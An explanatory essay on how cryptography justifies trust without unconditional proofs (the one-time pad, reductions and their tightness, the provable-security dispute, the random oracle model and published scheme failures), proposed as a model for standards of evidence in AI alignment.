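# Cryptography's heuristic security arguments as a precedent for standards of evidence in AI alignment

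## What cryptography can prove and what it takes on trust

Cryptography is the study of methods for communicating and computing safely when an adversary may be listening or interfering. Its best-known tools are encryption, which hides the content of a message from anyone who intercepts it, and digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Banks, web browsers and software updates depend on both. But nobody has proved, without assumptions, that the schemes in everyday use are secure. Cryptographers' reasons for trusting them include proofs that rely on unproved conjectures, as well as long records of failed attacks.

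Those grounds interest people who work on AI alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking it. They have no proofs for their systems either, and cryptographers have worked without such proofs for decades.

### Keys, attackers and bits of security

Goldreich's *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography* describes an encryption scheme as three efficient procedures, one each for generating keys, encrypting and decrypting. A key is a string of bits chosen at random. In private-key encryption, the two parties first agree on a secret key. In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes a key for encrypting and keeps a different key secret for decrypting, so people who have never met the receiver can send encrypted messages.

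The attacker is anyone who sees the encrypted message and wants to learn something about its content. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon assumed, as cryptographers still do, that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic in the long run, since users must expect an enemy to find out their method.

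An attacker with unlimited time can try every key, so the security of most ciphers depends on how much computation an attack takes. Theorists call a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n^2 or n^3. Practitioners estimate the number of steps and say that a scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k steps, so each additional bit doubles the work. At 128 bits, a common target, a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

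Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* (1995) suggests calling a system computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least some very large number of operations. For a practical cipher, nobody can say what the best algorithm is. Its security level in bits therefore reflects only the best attack known so far, and a new idea can lower it suddenly.

A long key does not guarantee a high level of security either. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, so there are 26! possible keys, or about 2^88. Shannon estimated that a device testing one key per microsecond would need some 3 × 10^12 years to find the right one, though he took 26! to be half its true value, so the figure should be about twice that. An attacker can work much faster by using letter frequencies. E is the most common letter in English, so the most common letter in the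 encrypted text probably stands for E, and the attacker can test that guess without knowing the rest of the key. Shannon pointed out that if every such test halved the number of remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough, so the cipher has almost no security despite its 88-bit key. The computer scientist Boaz Barak recounts in *Cartesian Cafe podcast interviews me on cryptography* that Mary, Queen of Scots, used a substitution cipher in a plot against her cousin, and that codebreakers deciphered her messages by counting letters.

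### The one-time pad

The one-time pad, which Shannon knew as the Vernam system, has an unconditional proof of security, meaning one that rests on no unproved conjecture. The sender writes the message as a string of bits, takes a random key of the same length, and combines the two position by position using exclusive-or, which gives 0 for equal bits and 1 for different bits. The message 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101. The receiver combines the ciphertext with the same key to recover 1011.

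An attacker who intercepts 1101 and tries all sixteen possible keys gets all sixteen possible messages, one from each key. Since every key was equally likely, each message is as likely as it was before the interception, and a faster computer wouldn't change that.

Shannon called this property perfect secrecy. It holds if, for every message M and every ciphertext E, the probability of M given E equals the probability of M beforehand:

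P(M | E) = P(M).

By Bayes' theorem, this is equivalent to P(E | M) = P(E), which means every message is equally likely to produce a given ciphertext.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. Under any one key, different messages must give different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not decrypt them, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. For any one message, some key must produce each ciphertext in use, because otherwise seeing a ciphertext that the message cannot produce would rule that message out. One key turns a message into only one ciphertext, so these keys all differ, and there are at least as many keys as ciphertexts. For messages of n bits, the key must therefore be at least n bits long, however the cipher is designed.

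The key is also safe to use only once. If a sender encrypts two messages with the same key, an attacker can combine the two ciphertexts, and the key cancels out. An attacker who knows one message and its ciphertext can compute the key. Every new message therefore needs new key material, delivered over a secure channel. According to Stinson's *Cryptography*, this burden has limited the pad's commercial use, though the pad has been used in military and diplomatic settings.

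Shannon's proof of perfect secrecy assumes a truly random key that stays secret, and it does not cover tampering. An attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, even without knowing what the message was, and the receiver cannot detect the change.

### Why practical ciphers lack such a proof

People want to encrypt gigabytes with a key of a few hundred bits, but Shannon's theorem shows that a key this short can't provide perfect secrecy. Once an attacker has intercepted enough ciphertext, usually only one readable message fits it. Shannon found that about 50 letters are nearly always enough for simple substitution in English. The attacker then has all the information needed to recover the message, and the only remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required.

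A proof of security would have to show that an attacker can't avoid this work by any method, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Shannon noted that designers had often built ciphers to resist every known method of solution, but that those ciphers then prompted new methods that broke them.

Cryptographers have since reduced the requirement to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on a typical input. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because a computer does it at once, while recovering the primes from the product seems to take far longer. Goldreich states that practical private-key encryption exists if and only if one-way functions exist. Such encryption requires a one-way function because encrypting a known message is a quick computation that starts from the key, and attackers who could reverse it would have a key.

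Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where a finished grid takes seconds to check but may take very long to find. Every problem in P is also in NP. The open question is whether the two classes are equal, and most computer scientists believe they are not.

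A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP. To see why, suppose P equals NP, and an attacker has an output of some easily computed function f and wants an n-bit input that produces it. The attacker first asks whether any such input begins with 0. This question is in NP, since anyone can check a proposed input by computing f, so a fast algorithm can answer it. The answer fixes the first bit. The attacker then asks about the second bit, and after n questions has a complete input. This method works for every such f, so no function is one-way if P equals NP.

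Even if P differs from NP, secure ciphers are not known to exist. Some problems would be hard in their worst cases, but a cipher must be hard to break for nearly every random key. A proof that P equals NP would not necessarily break any ciphers either. The former government cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that the fast algorithm might be fast only by theorists' definition and too slow for anyone to run.

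In late 2026, after a run of AI results in neighboring areas, experts disagreed sharply about how far off a proof that P differs from NP was. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He argued that a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and that no one has a good approach to that. Scott Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), responded to a proof by OpenAI that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Aaronson had not expected a result of that kind to be much easier than P versus NP, and now felt that a proof that P differs from NP was "not far".

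In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such computations could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result supplies no technique for proving P ≠ NP. Even if Aaronson turns out to be right, someone would still have to prove that one-way functions exist.

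Widely held beliefs about hardness can also be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is a standard NP problem that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Researchers derived many further results from the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, 27 years after it was proposed, by finding a faster algorithm. The algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time and gives nothing new for many other NP problems, so it does not settle P versus NP.

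### Security as a game

Any argument that a cipher is secure, with or without assumptions, needs a definition of "secure". For most of history, designers had no definition and relied on the cipher looking hard to break. During the American Civil War, the Confederates believed that the Vigenère cipher, which switches between several substitution tables, was unbreakable. Barak says that Charles Babbage had cracked it in 1854 and that Union officers routinely read Confederate messages.

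A modern security definition takes the form of a game, with rules for what the attacker may see and do and for what counts as winning. A standard one for encryption goes like this:

1. A referee picks a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker submits any messages they like and receives the encryption of each.
3. The attacker names two messages of equal length, say SELL and HOLD. The referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two and hands over the result.
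4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which of the two messages the referee chose.

The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker wins noticeably more than half the time, which is the success rate of blind guessing. The rules deliberately favor the attacker, because someone who cannot tell apart the encryptions of two messages they chose themselves will hardly learn anything about a message they have never seen. Goldreich expresses the same idea by saying that anything an attacker can efficiently compute from the public information, they could also have computed without it.

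The game has consequences that a designer might not foresee. For example, an attacker can always beat a cipher that encrypts the same message in the same way each time. The attacker asks for the encryption of SELL in step 2 and compares it with what comes back in step 3. This weakness matters in practice because an eavesdropper can see when a sender repeats a message. To be secure in this sense, a scheme has to mix something new into each encryption. The one-time pad is secure in a restricted version of the game, in which the referee encrypts a single message and answers no other requests. Every attacker, however powerful, wins that version exactly half the time.

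The definition does not cover anything the rules leave out. This game allows a scheme to reveal the length of a message, and the attacker cannot time the computer doing the encryption or bribe the person who holds the key.

### What stands in for proof

Cryptographers can define security but can't prove unconditionally that a scheme meets the definition, so they rely on three kinds of support. A reduction is a procedure that turns any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a problem that people believe to be hard. An idealized model lets cryptographers write proofs about a scheme by replacing a real component with a perfect imaginary one. For example, they might replace a practical hash function, which scrambles data into a short fingerprint, with a truly random function. In public cryptanalysis, people openly try to break a scheme or weakened versions of it, often over many years.

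In 1949, Shannon described two ways to make a cipher hard to break. A designer could study the attacker's possible methods in general terms and build a cipher to resist them all, or could ensure that breaking the cipher requires solving "some problem known to be laborious". Trust in cryptography still explicitly relies on failed attacks. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They issued the statement after their unreleased models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

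### The question for AI alignment

Developers may have to decide whether to rely on a very capable AI system without a proof that it is safe. They can test the system on many tasks, but they will then use it on tasks they did not test, much as a cipher must resist attacks that its designers did not try. One possible standard of evidence, modeled on cryptography, would combine a precise definition, conditional proofs, idealized models and a record of failed attacks.

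The answer matters most for the first critical try, the first deployment of an AI system so capable that an alignment failure could not be corrected afterwards. When a cipher fails, its users can usually switch to another, with some difficulty and some secrets lost. Developers who misjudged the evidence at the first critical try could not recover by switching systems.

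## Reductions: security proved from an unproved assumption

When cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure", they nearly always mean that they have a reduction, a way to turn any successful attack into a solution to a problem they assume is hard. This hardness assumption is an unproved claim that no feasible algorithm solves the problem. If the assumption is true, no feasible attack exists. If it is false, the scheme may still be secure, but the reduction gives no reason to trust it.

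### A stream cipher, step by step

A stream cipher avoids the long key of the one-time pad by stretching a short key into a long string of bits and using that string as the pad. The stretching procedure, G, is a pseudorandom generator if no feasible test can distinguish its output from truly random bits.

A test is a program that reads a string and outputs either "generator" or "random". Its advantage is the probability that it outputs "generator" when the string comes from G, minus the probability that it does so when the string is truly random. A program that always outputs "generator" has an advantage of 0. A test with unlimited time could try every key and check whether any produces the string, so the assumption can only concern feasible tests. Suppose no feasible test has an advantage above 2^-80, which is less than one in a trillion trillion.

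Now take an attacker who plays the one-message version of the encryption game against the stream cipher and wins with probability 1/2 + ε. Anyone could use that attacker as a component of a test:

1. The test receives a string R, which is either output from G or truly random.
2. The test plays the referee. It asks the attacker for two messages, tosses a coin to choose one, combines that message with R by exclusive-or and hands over the result.
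3. If the attacker guesses the coin toss correctly, the test answers "generator". Otherwise it answers "random".

If R came from G, the attacker plays the ordinary game against the stream cipher and guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. If R is truly random, the ciphertext is a one-time pad encryption, and every attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/2. The test's advantage is the difference, ε. An attacker who won 60% of games would give a test with an advantage of 0.1. Since no feasible test has an advantage above 2^-80, no feasible attacker can win with probability above 1/2 + 2^-80.

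The argument uses nothing about the attacker except their guesses, so it covers methods of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

The assumption about G remains. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in 1999 that any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, but their construction is far too inefficient for practical use. Stream ciphers such as ChaCha20 instead use fast generators, which cryptographers trust because years of attacks on them have failed.

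### The loss over many messages

Suppose a server encrypts q messages, each with a fresh key. In the corresponding game, the attacker submits q pairs of messages. The referee tosses one coin and encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second message of every pair. The attacker again wins with probability 1/2 + ε.

To bound ε, cryptographers imagine replacing the generator's pads with truly random ones, one at a time. This gives games numbered 0 to q. In game 0 all the pads come from G, and in game q all are random. The attacker's chance of winning falls from 1/2 + ε to 1/2 over these q steps, so the average fall per step is ε/q.

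The test for this setting picks one of the q positions at random and puts its string R there. It fills the earlier positions with random pads and the later ones with output from G, using keys that it draws itself. If it picked position i, the attacker is playing game i − 1 when R came from G and game i when R is random. As before, the test answers "generator" when the attacker guesses correctly. Its advantage is therefore the average fall, ε/q, and since this is at most 2^-80,

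ε ≤ q × 2^-80.

For q = 2^40, or about a trillion messages, the bound is only 2^-40, so the proof no longer rules out an attacker with an advantage of about one in a trillion. To restore a bound of 2^-80, the designer would need a generator that no feasible test can distinguish from random with an advantage above 2^-120.

The tightness of a reduction is how much of the attacker's success carries over to solving the hard problem. The one-message reduction is tight because the test's advantage equals the attacker's. The reduction for q messages loses a factor of q. A reduction can also lose time, if the procedure built from the attacker runs much longer than the attacker.

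In this example the loss corresponds to a real attack. If every message begins with the same known greeting, the attacker can work out the beginning of every pad. They can then try keys one by one and compare each key's output with all q pads at once, so each guess is q times as likely to match a key in use. A longer key makes up for this. For many other reductions, nobody knows an attack that exploits the loss, and it is unclear whether the scheme is weaker than the hard problem or the loss comes only from the proof.

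Theorists often ignore such losses. They count a scheme as secure if the attacker's edge shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length, and multiplying that edge by a polynomial number of messages doesn't change this. But practitioners have to choose a specific key length, and the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes warn in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that a large tightness gap can make a guarantee meaningless at practical sizes. If designers choose parameters as if the reduction were tight, the proof guarantees less security than they think.

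### What makes an assumption good

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) defends reductions on the grounds that people can judge a simple assumption much better than a complicated one. He is answering what he calls the devil's argument, that cryptographers have to assume something anyway, so they could skip the proof and assume that the scheme is secure. That assumption can be complicated, because a security definition may involve several parties with conflicting aims. The definition may even be impossible to satisfy.

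Goldreich's main example is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When researchers first defined such proofs, they doubted that any existed for hard problems, and he writes that students still react the same way. But such proofs do exist if one-way functions do, and most people readily believe that some processes are hard to reverse. A reduction can thus replace a guess about an unfamiliar object with a guess about a familiar one.

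A good assumption should also be testable. Moni Naor proposed in 2003 that cryptographers classify assumptions by how hard it is to verify a counterexample. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) informally defines a falsifiable assumption as one that comes with an efficient game that no efficient adversary should win with a noticeable advantage. In the game for factoring, a referee multiplies two large random primes and publishes the product, and an adversary wins by returning the primes. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Some schemes instead assume that whoever produces a certain pair of numbers must "know" a third number that links them. This is much harder to refute, because a challenger would have to show that someone who produced the pair does not know the third number.

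Testability alone is a weak requirement. "This scheme is secure" is usually falsifiable too, since the security definition is itself a game. In a position paper on cryptographic assumptions, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai therefore argued that an assumption should be independent of the scheme it supports. They worried about a growing number of new assumptions that were complicated to state and hard to separate from the constructions that used them. More people try to attack an assumption that many schemes share, because breaking it brings more fame and does more damage. An assumption that only one scheme needs may survive because nobody has bothered to attack it.

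Some schemes can't meet these standards. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* uses a method due to Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs for showing that a scheme has no reduction of the usual kind, which uses the attacker only through questions and answers. The method requires two attackers. One has unlimited computing power and breaks the scheme, and the other is an efficient imitation that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from the first. If a reduction existed, it would win the assumption's game with the help of the unlimited attacker. It would also win with the imitation, because otherwise the game could be used to tell the two apart. The reduction and the imitation together would then form an efficient algorithm that wins the game, so the assumption would be false.

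Even a well-chosen assumption can weaken gradually. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) describes how this happened to Rainbow, a signature scheme in a competition for quantum-resistant cryptography held by the US standards agency NIST. New attacks during the competition weakened the problems Rainbow relied on, one of them by a factor of 2^20, and parameter changes hid the weakness for a time. In 2022 Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a secret key in about two days at one of the proposed parameter sizes, and NIST did not choose Rainbow. In 2026 an AI-assisted attack weakened HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST competition, though breaking HAWK at full size remained impractical.

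Experts can also lose confidence in a proof's premise while the scheme stays in use. Several quantum-resistant schemes use ring-LWE, the problem of recovering a secret from equations that each contain a small random error. In 2012 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev proved that ring-LWE is hard if certain problems on ideal lattices, which are regular grids of points with extra algebraic structure, are hard in the worst case. Daniel J. Bernstein argues on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that attacks have since weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now advocate relying on them. If he is right, the theorem still holds but gives little assurance. That would not break ring-LWE, because the reduction turns an attack on ring-LWE into an attack on ideal lattices, not the reverse.

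### How schemes with proofs have failed

According to Koblitz and Menezes, a security proof has four components: a description of the protocol, a definition of the adversary and its goal, the assumptions, and the proof itself. Any of them can be faulty, and in 2001 researchers found two different faults in one widely used method.

OAEP scrambles a message with random bits before encrypting it with a public-key function such as RSA. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994 with a security proof. Cryptographers widely believed that the proof covered a demanding version of the encryption game, in which the attacker may also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one they have to identify. Victor Shoup found that the proof covered only attackers who make all those requests before they see the ciphertext they have to identify. He also showed that no reduction of the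 usual kind could prove the stronger claim for every suitable public-key function. Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues soon proved it for OAEP with RSA, using a special property of RSA, though their reduction was less tight. Nobody had used the gap in the original proof to break the scheme.

The other fault did lead to an attack. In 2001, James Manger showed that an attacker can decrypt messages by sending altered ciphertexts to a server that uses RSA with OAEP, if the server's error messages or response times reveal why it rejects each one. The security definition did not include error messages or response times, so even a flawless proof would not have ruled out this attack.

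An error in the security proof for OCB2 hid a serious weakness. OCB2, which Rogaway designed in 2004, is a method for using a block cipher to encrypt messages and detect tampering at the same time. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that, even when the block cipher is sound, an attacker who sees the encryption of one suitably chosen message can forge another that the receiver will accept. Other researchers quickly extended the attack to decrypt messages. The proof relied on a theorem about a component of OCB2, but OCB2 used the component in a way that the theorem did not allow.

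Sometimes the proof concerns a protocol slightly different from the one people use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, and they compute a shared secret key from these points. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the numbers match, which should expose an intruder who has altered the points in transit. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this protocol. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

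Koblitz and Menezes trace the failure to a simplification. Real devices calculated the six digits from only the x values, while Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object and used all of it in the calculation. An intruder could therefore replace both y values with 0 without changing the displays. If both devices had drawn even secret numbers, which happens a quarter of the time, they then agreed on the key 0, which the intruder also knew. In Lindell's version, the displays would almost certainly have differed. Koblitz and Menezes consider this kind of simplification riskier than treating a hash function as perfectly random, an idealization that has also been criticized.

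AI systems have made such errors much easier to find. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents propose attacks, test them and pass the reproducible ones to a human researcher. Eight published constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. Each failure occurred one level above the supporting assumption, so the scheme was broken even though the underlying problem could still be as hard as assumed.

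One of the eight was a commitment scheme, which should let a sender fix a message now and reveal it later without being able to change it. Naskrecki's collaborator Lukasz Olejnik explains in *AI grinding* that the rule for checking an opened commitment allowed a multiplier of zero. This reduces the check to 0 = 0, so the sender can open the commitment to any message. Another was a voting protocol that was meant to protect voters from coercion by letting them produce fake receipts, but the fake receipts had different statistics from the real ones, so a coercer could tell them apart.

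Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *Key Recovery from Residue-Confined Errors in the Pradhan CRT-RLWE Construction*, found a failure in a reduction from ring-LWE itself. The scheme they attacked allows computation on encrypted data, and its designers claimed that it was at least as hard to break as ring-LWE. Ring-LWE is hard because of its small random errors, without which ordinary algebra recovers the secret. This scheme passes the errors through an encoding step that turns every error into zero for some error distributions the designers allowed. An attacker can then compute the secret key from the public key by what amounts to a division, which is usually possible. The claimed reduction failed because it did not preserve the distribution of the errors. Olejnik says he found the problem on the day he began examining the scheme's paper, in the month a journal published it.

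AI attacks have also uncovered mistakes in the proofs themselves. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which measures how well language models break published schemes, reports a previously unpublished error in the proof for KINDI, an early candidate in the NIST competition. KINDI lets two parties share a key by sending it encrypted. A lemma in the proof held that only one ciphertext could decrypt to a given key, but slightly altered ciphertexts can decrypt to the same key. In a game that allows decryption requests, an attacker can therefore alter the ciphertext they have to identify and request the decryption of the altered version.

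Nobody can calculate from these cases how often proved schemes fail, because researchers looked for failures and reported the ones they found. Naskrecki also lists three targets for which no attack was found, though their guarantees were narrower than a casual reader might think.

### The dispute over "provable security"

In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argue that the theorem-proof style of mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to public-key security and frequently leads to "confusing and misleading" papers. They object partly to the word "proof", which suggests complete certainty and discourages outsiders from checking the details. They prefer "argument", since people expect to question an argument. They also worry that practitioners will mistake a conditional theorem for an unconditional guarantee and that researchers will stop studying a scheme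 once somebody has "proved" it secure.

A proof can even mislead the designer. Hugo Krawczyk modified a key-agreement protocol called MQV and left out a check on public keys that seemed unnecessary for his security proof. The check was there to stop a known attack. The proof turned out to have flaws, and the attack worked against some versions of the new protocol.

Koblitz and Menezes want to keep security proofs. They accept that proofs force authors to be precise, and that they rule out whole classes of attack so testers can concentrate on the rest. An obstacle to finding a proof may also point to a real weakness.

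Goldreich's reply, written after their article first appeared online, calls their claims "utterly wrong". He opens with a remark by the engineer Isidor Goldreich that one can build a cabin without foundations, "but not a lasting building". He argues that cryptography needs rigor more than other fields do because it deals with adversaries. A bridge engineer can learn what wind and traffic normally do, but an adversary acts after the design is finished and looks for situations the designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition about likely attacks is of little use. In his view, designers may make assumptions about an adversary's computing power but not about its strategy.

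Goldreich also dislikes the term "provable security", though for a different reason. He argues that researchers who have established that a scheme is secure should simply say so, and that those who have not should call its security a conjecture.

The failures support much of what Koblitz and Menezes say about how far to trust a published proof. Experts believed the proofs for OAEP and OCB2 for years. Goldreich writes that a rigorous inference is "universally valid", but this holds only if the inference is correct and is about the scheme that people actually use, and readers of a new paper can't be sure of either. Proofs still matter, though. Shoup could find the gap in the OAEP proof because its authors had written down a precise claim and an argument for it, and others could then repair it.

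The record of schemes without reductions partly supports Goldreich. Witness encryption lets a sender lock a message so that only someone with a solution to a given puzzle can read it. To make it efficient, some designers relied on heuristic arguments instead of reductions, and *Breaking ADP-Based Witness Encryption* (El Gebali, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on schemes of this type. But AES, the standard block cipher since 2001, has no reduction to a simpler problem and has outlasted many schemes that have one. Cryptographers assume its security directly, and decades of failed attempts to break it support that assumption. The foundation Goldreich asks for is also an assumption of this kind, and a reduction only lets many schemes rely on it.

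The two sides also partly address different questions. Koblitz and Menezes ask what a user may conclude from a paper that claims a proof. Goldreich limits his essay to how researchers should work, and he agrees that applying their results takes judgment. A user can accept his standard for research and still treat a new proof as one piece of evidence, worth more once others have checked it and attacked the scheme.

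Proof checking is likely to improve. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) expects language models to find errors in security proofs. Researchers can also write proofs in a form that a computer verifies line by line, which could have caught the invalid steps in the OAEP and OCB2 proofs. It would not have caught the Bluetooth flaw, because the computer would have checked Lindell's argument, not the devices, which left out the y values.

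## The random oracle model: proofs about an imaginary hash function

The security proofs for OAEP, including the repaired one, concern a version of the scheme that nobody can run, in which a truly random function replaces the hash functions that scramble the message. This is called the random oracle model. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the cryptographer Ran Canetti says it is hard to find a cryptographic application today whose security analysis doesn't rely on this model.

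### A function that nobody can build

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits. A good hash function is quick to compute and hard to reverse, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same output. The outputs look random, so changing one letter of the input gives an output with no visible relation to the original. But SHA-256 is a fixed public procedure, so anyone who runs it on the same input gets the same 256 bits.

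A random oracle is an imaginary replacement for such a function. It works like a box to which everyone, including the attacker, can send inputs. When the box receives a new input, it tosses 256 coins, returns the result, and records it so that anyone who sends the same input again gets the same answer. The only way to learn the output for an input is to send that input to the box. No real function works like this. Just storing a truly random function for 256-bit inputs would require a table with 2^256 entries, or about 10^77.

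Bellare and Rogaway set out the random oracle method in 1993. A designer describes a scheme in which all parties use the random oracle, proves that scheme secure, usually with a reduction, and then replaces the oracle with a real hash function. The proof is ordinary mathematics, but it covers only the scheme with the oracle. The replacement is heuristic because no general theorem extends the result to the scheme with a real hash function such as SHA-256. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi note in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998) that Bellare and Rogaway warned against treating such a proof as a guarantee for real implementations.

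### A proof for RSA signatures

In the RSA signature scheme, the signer publishes a number N, which is the product of two large secret primes, and an exponent e. Anyone can raise a number x to the power e and take the remainder after dividing by N. Recovering x from a random remainder seems infeasible without the primes, and the RSA assumption is that no feasible algorithm can do it. The signer knows the primes and uses them to compute a secret exponent d, which reverses the operation.

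To sign a message m, the signer computes its hash H(m), which in this scheme is a number below N, and then the signature

σ = H(m)^d mod N.

A reader raises σ to the power e and checks that the result is H(m). For example, with the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a message whose hash is 4 has the signature 16, because 4^7 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The reader computes 16^3 = 4096, which leaves a remainder of 4, the message's hash.

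Without the hash, a forger could easily produce a valid signature by picking any σ, computing σ^e and presenting the result as the message, though the message would be gibberish. With the hash, the forger would also need to find a message whose hash is σ^e.

In the security game for signatures, the forger sees the public key and can request signatures on any messages they like. They win by producing a valid signature on some other message. Suppose a forger wins with probability ε and sends at most q different messages to the oracle, including every message they ask the signer to sign and the one they forge. The reduction receives a random number y below N and must find the x for which x^e leaves the remainder y. It runs the forger and plays the parts of both the signer and the oracle:

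1. The reduction picks a random position i between 1 and q.
2. When the forger asks for the hash of the i-th message, the reduction answers y.
3. For every other message, it picks a random number r below N and gives r^e mod N as the hash.
4. If the forger requests a signature on one of these other messages, the reduction returns the r it picked, which is a valid signature. If the forger requests a signature on the i-th message, the reduction gives up.
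5. If the forger produces a signature σ on the i-th message, then σ^e mod N = y, so σ is the x that the reduction needs.

The reduction can sign without knowing d because it chooses the signature before setting the hash. With the toy values, it could pick r = 16 as the signature and then set the message's hash to 4.

The forger sees nothing unusual. Raising to the power e only rearranges the numbers below N, so r^e mod N is just as random as r, and y is random too. The answers therefore contain no clue about i, and the forged message is the i-th one with probability 1/q. The reduction solves the RSA problem with probability ε/q. If no feasible algorithm can solve it with probability above 2^-128, then a forger who makes 2^60 hash queries has

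ε ≤ 2^60 × 2^-128 = 2^-68.

The proof is not tight, since it loses a factor of q, but the remaining chance is still below one in 10^20.

The argument works only because the forger has to request every hash. A forger attacking the real scheme can compute SHA-256 privately, so the reduction could not read the inputs or set the outputs. Canetti and his colleagues wrote separate conclusions, and in his, Canetti calls this a serious loss because someone might break the real signature scheme without knowing how to solve the RSA problem.

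### A scheme that fails with every real hash function

Canetti and his coauthors designed a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure no matter which real hash function replaces it.

A simpler scheme that fails only with SHA-256 shows the basic idea. The designer takes a secure signature scheme and adds a step. Before signing a message, the signer hashes the message with SHA-256 and also sends it to the oracle. If the two outputs agree, the signer reveals the secret key. With a random oracle, they agree with probability 2^-256 for any given message, so the key is almost never revealed. Once SHA-256 replaces the oracle, they always agree, and the signer reveals the key at the first request for a signature.

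Users of this scheme could protect themselves by choosing a different hash function. To make the scheme insecure with every hash function, the designer lets the attacker supply the function. The signer now treats each message as a program and runs the program on its own text. If the output matches the oracle's output for the same text, the signer reveals the key.

With a random oracle, the attacker has to write the program before learning the oracle's answer for its text. Changing the program to output that answer would change its text, and the oracle would return a new random answer for the new text. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2^-256, so the probability that at least one of 2^60 attempts succeeds is at most 2^-196.

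With a real hash function, the attacker submits the function's code. The signer runs that code on the code's own text and compares the output with the hash of that text. They match, so the signer reveals the key. Picking the hash function at random from a large family doesn't prevent this attack, because everyone must know which function was picked in order to check signatures, and the attacker can include that information in the submitted code.

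The signer might still have to run a very slow program. No single polynomial limits the running time of every possible hash function, so a signer that allowed for all of them would not be efficient. Canetti and colleagues therefore require the attacker to attach a short proof that the program gives the right output. Silvio Micali's method produces proofs that the signer can check much faster than it could run the program.

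The same trick works for encryption and practically any other cryptographic application. Many cryptographers had believed that a proof with a random oracle ruled out "structural flaws", so any attack on the real scheme would have to exploit a defect in its hash function. The counterexample refutes this belief, because the attacker needs only a program that computes the function.

The attack depends on giving the hash function its own description as input. The paper left open whether a function could avoid the problem if it took only inputs that were short compared with its description.

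### The dispute over random oracles

Canetti and his coauthors described their schemes as "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the same flaw. They disagreed about what their result implied, and each wrote his own conclusions. Canetti considered the random oracle a bad abstraction. He hoped researchers could identify specific useful properties of random oracles that real functions can also have, and base proofs on those.

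Goldreich argued that a conclusion without a justification has no place in science, a point he later made about rigor in general. In his view, a proof with a random oracle is no evidence that the real scheme is secure. He accepted such a proof as a sanity check, since designers should discard a scheme that fails even with a perfect hash function. But he thought so many people misunderstood these proofs that authors should leave them out of their papers for the time being.

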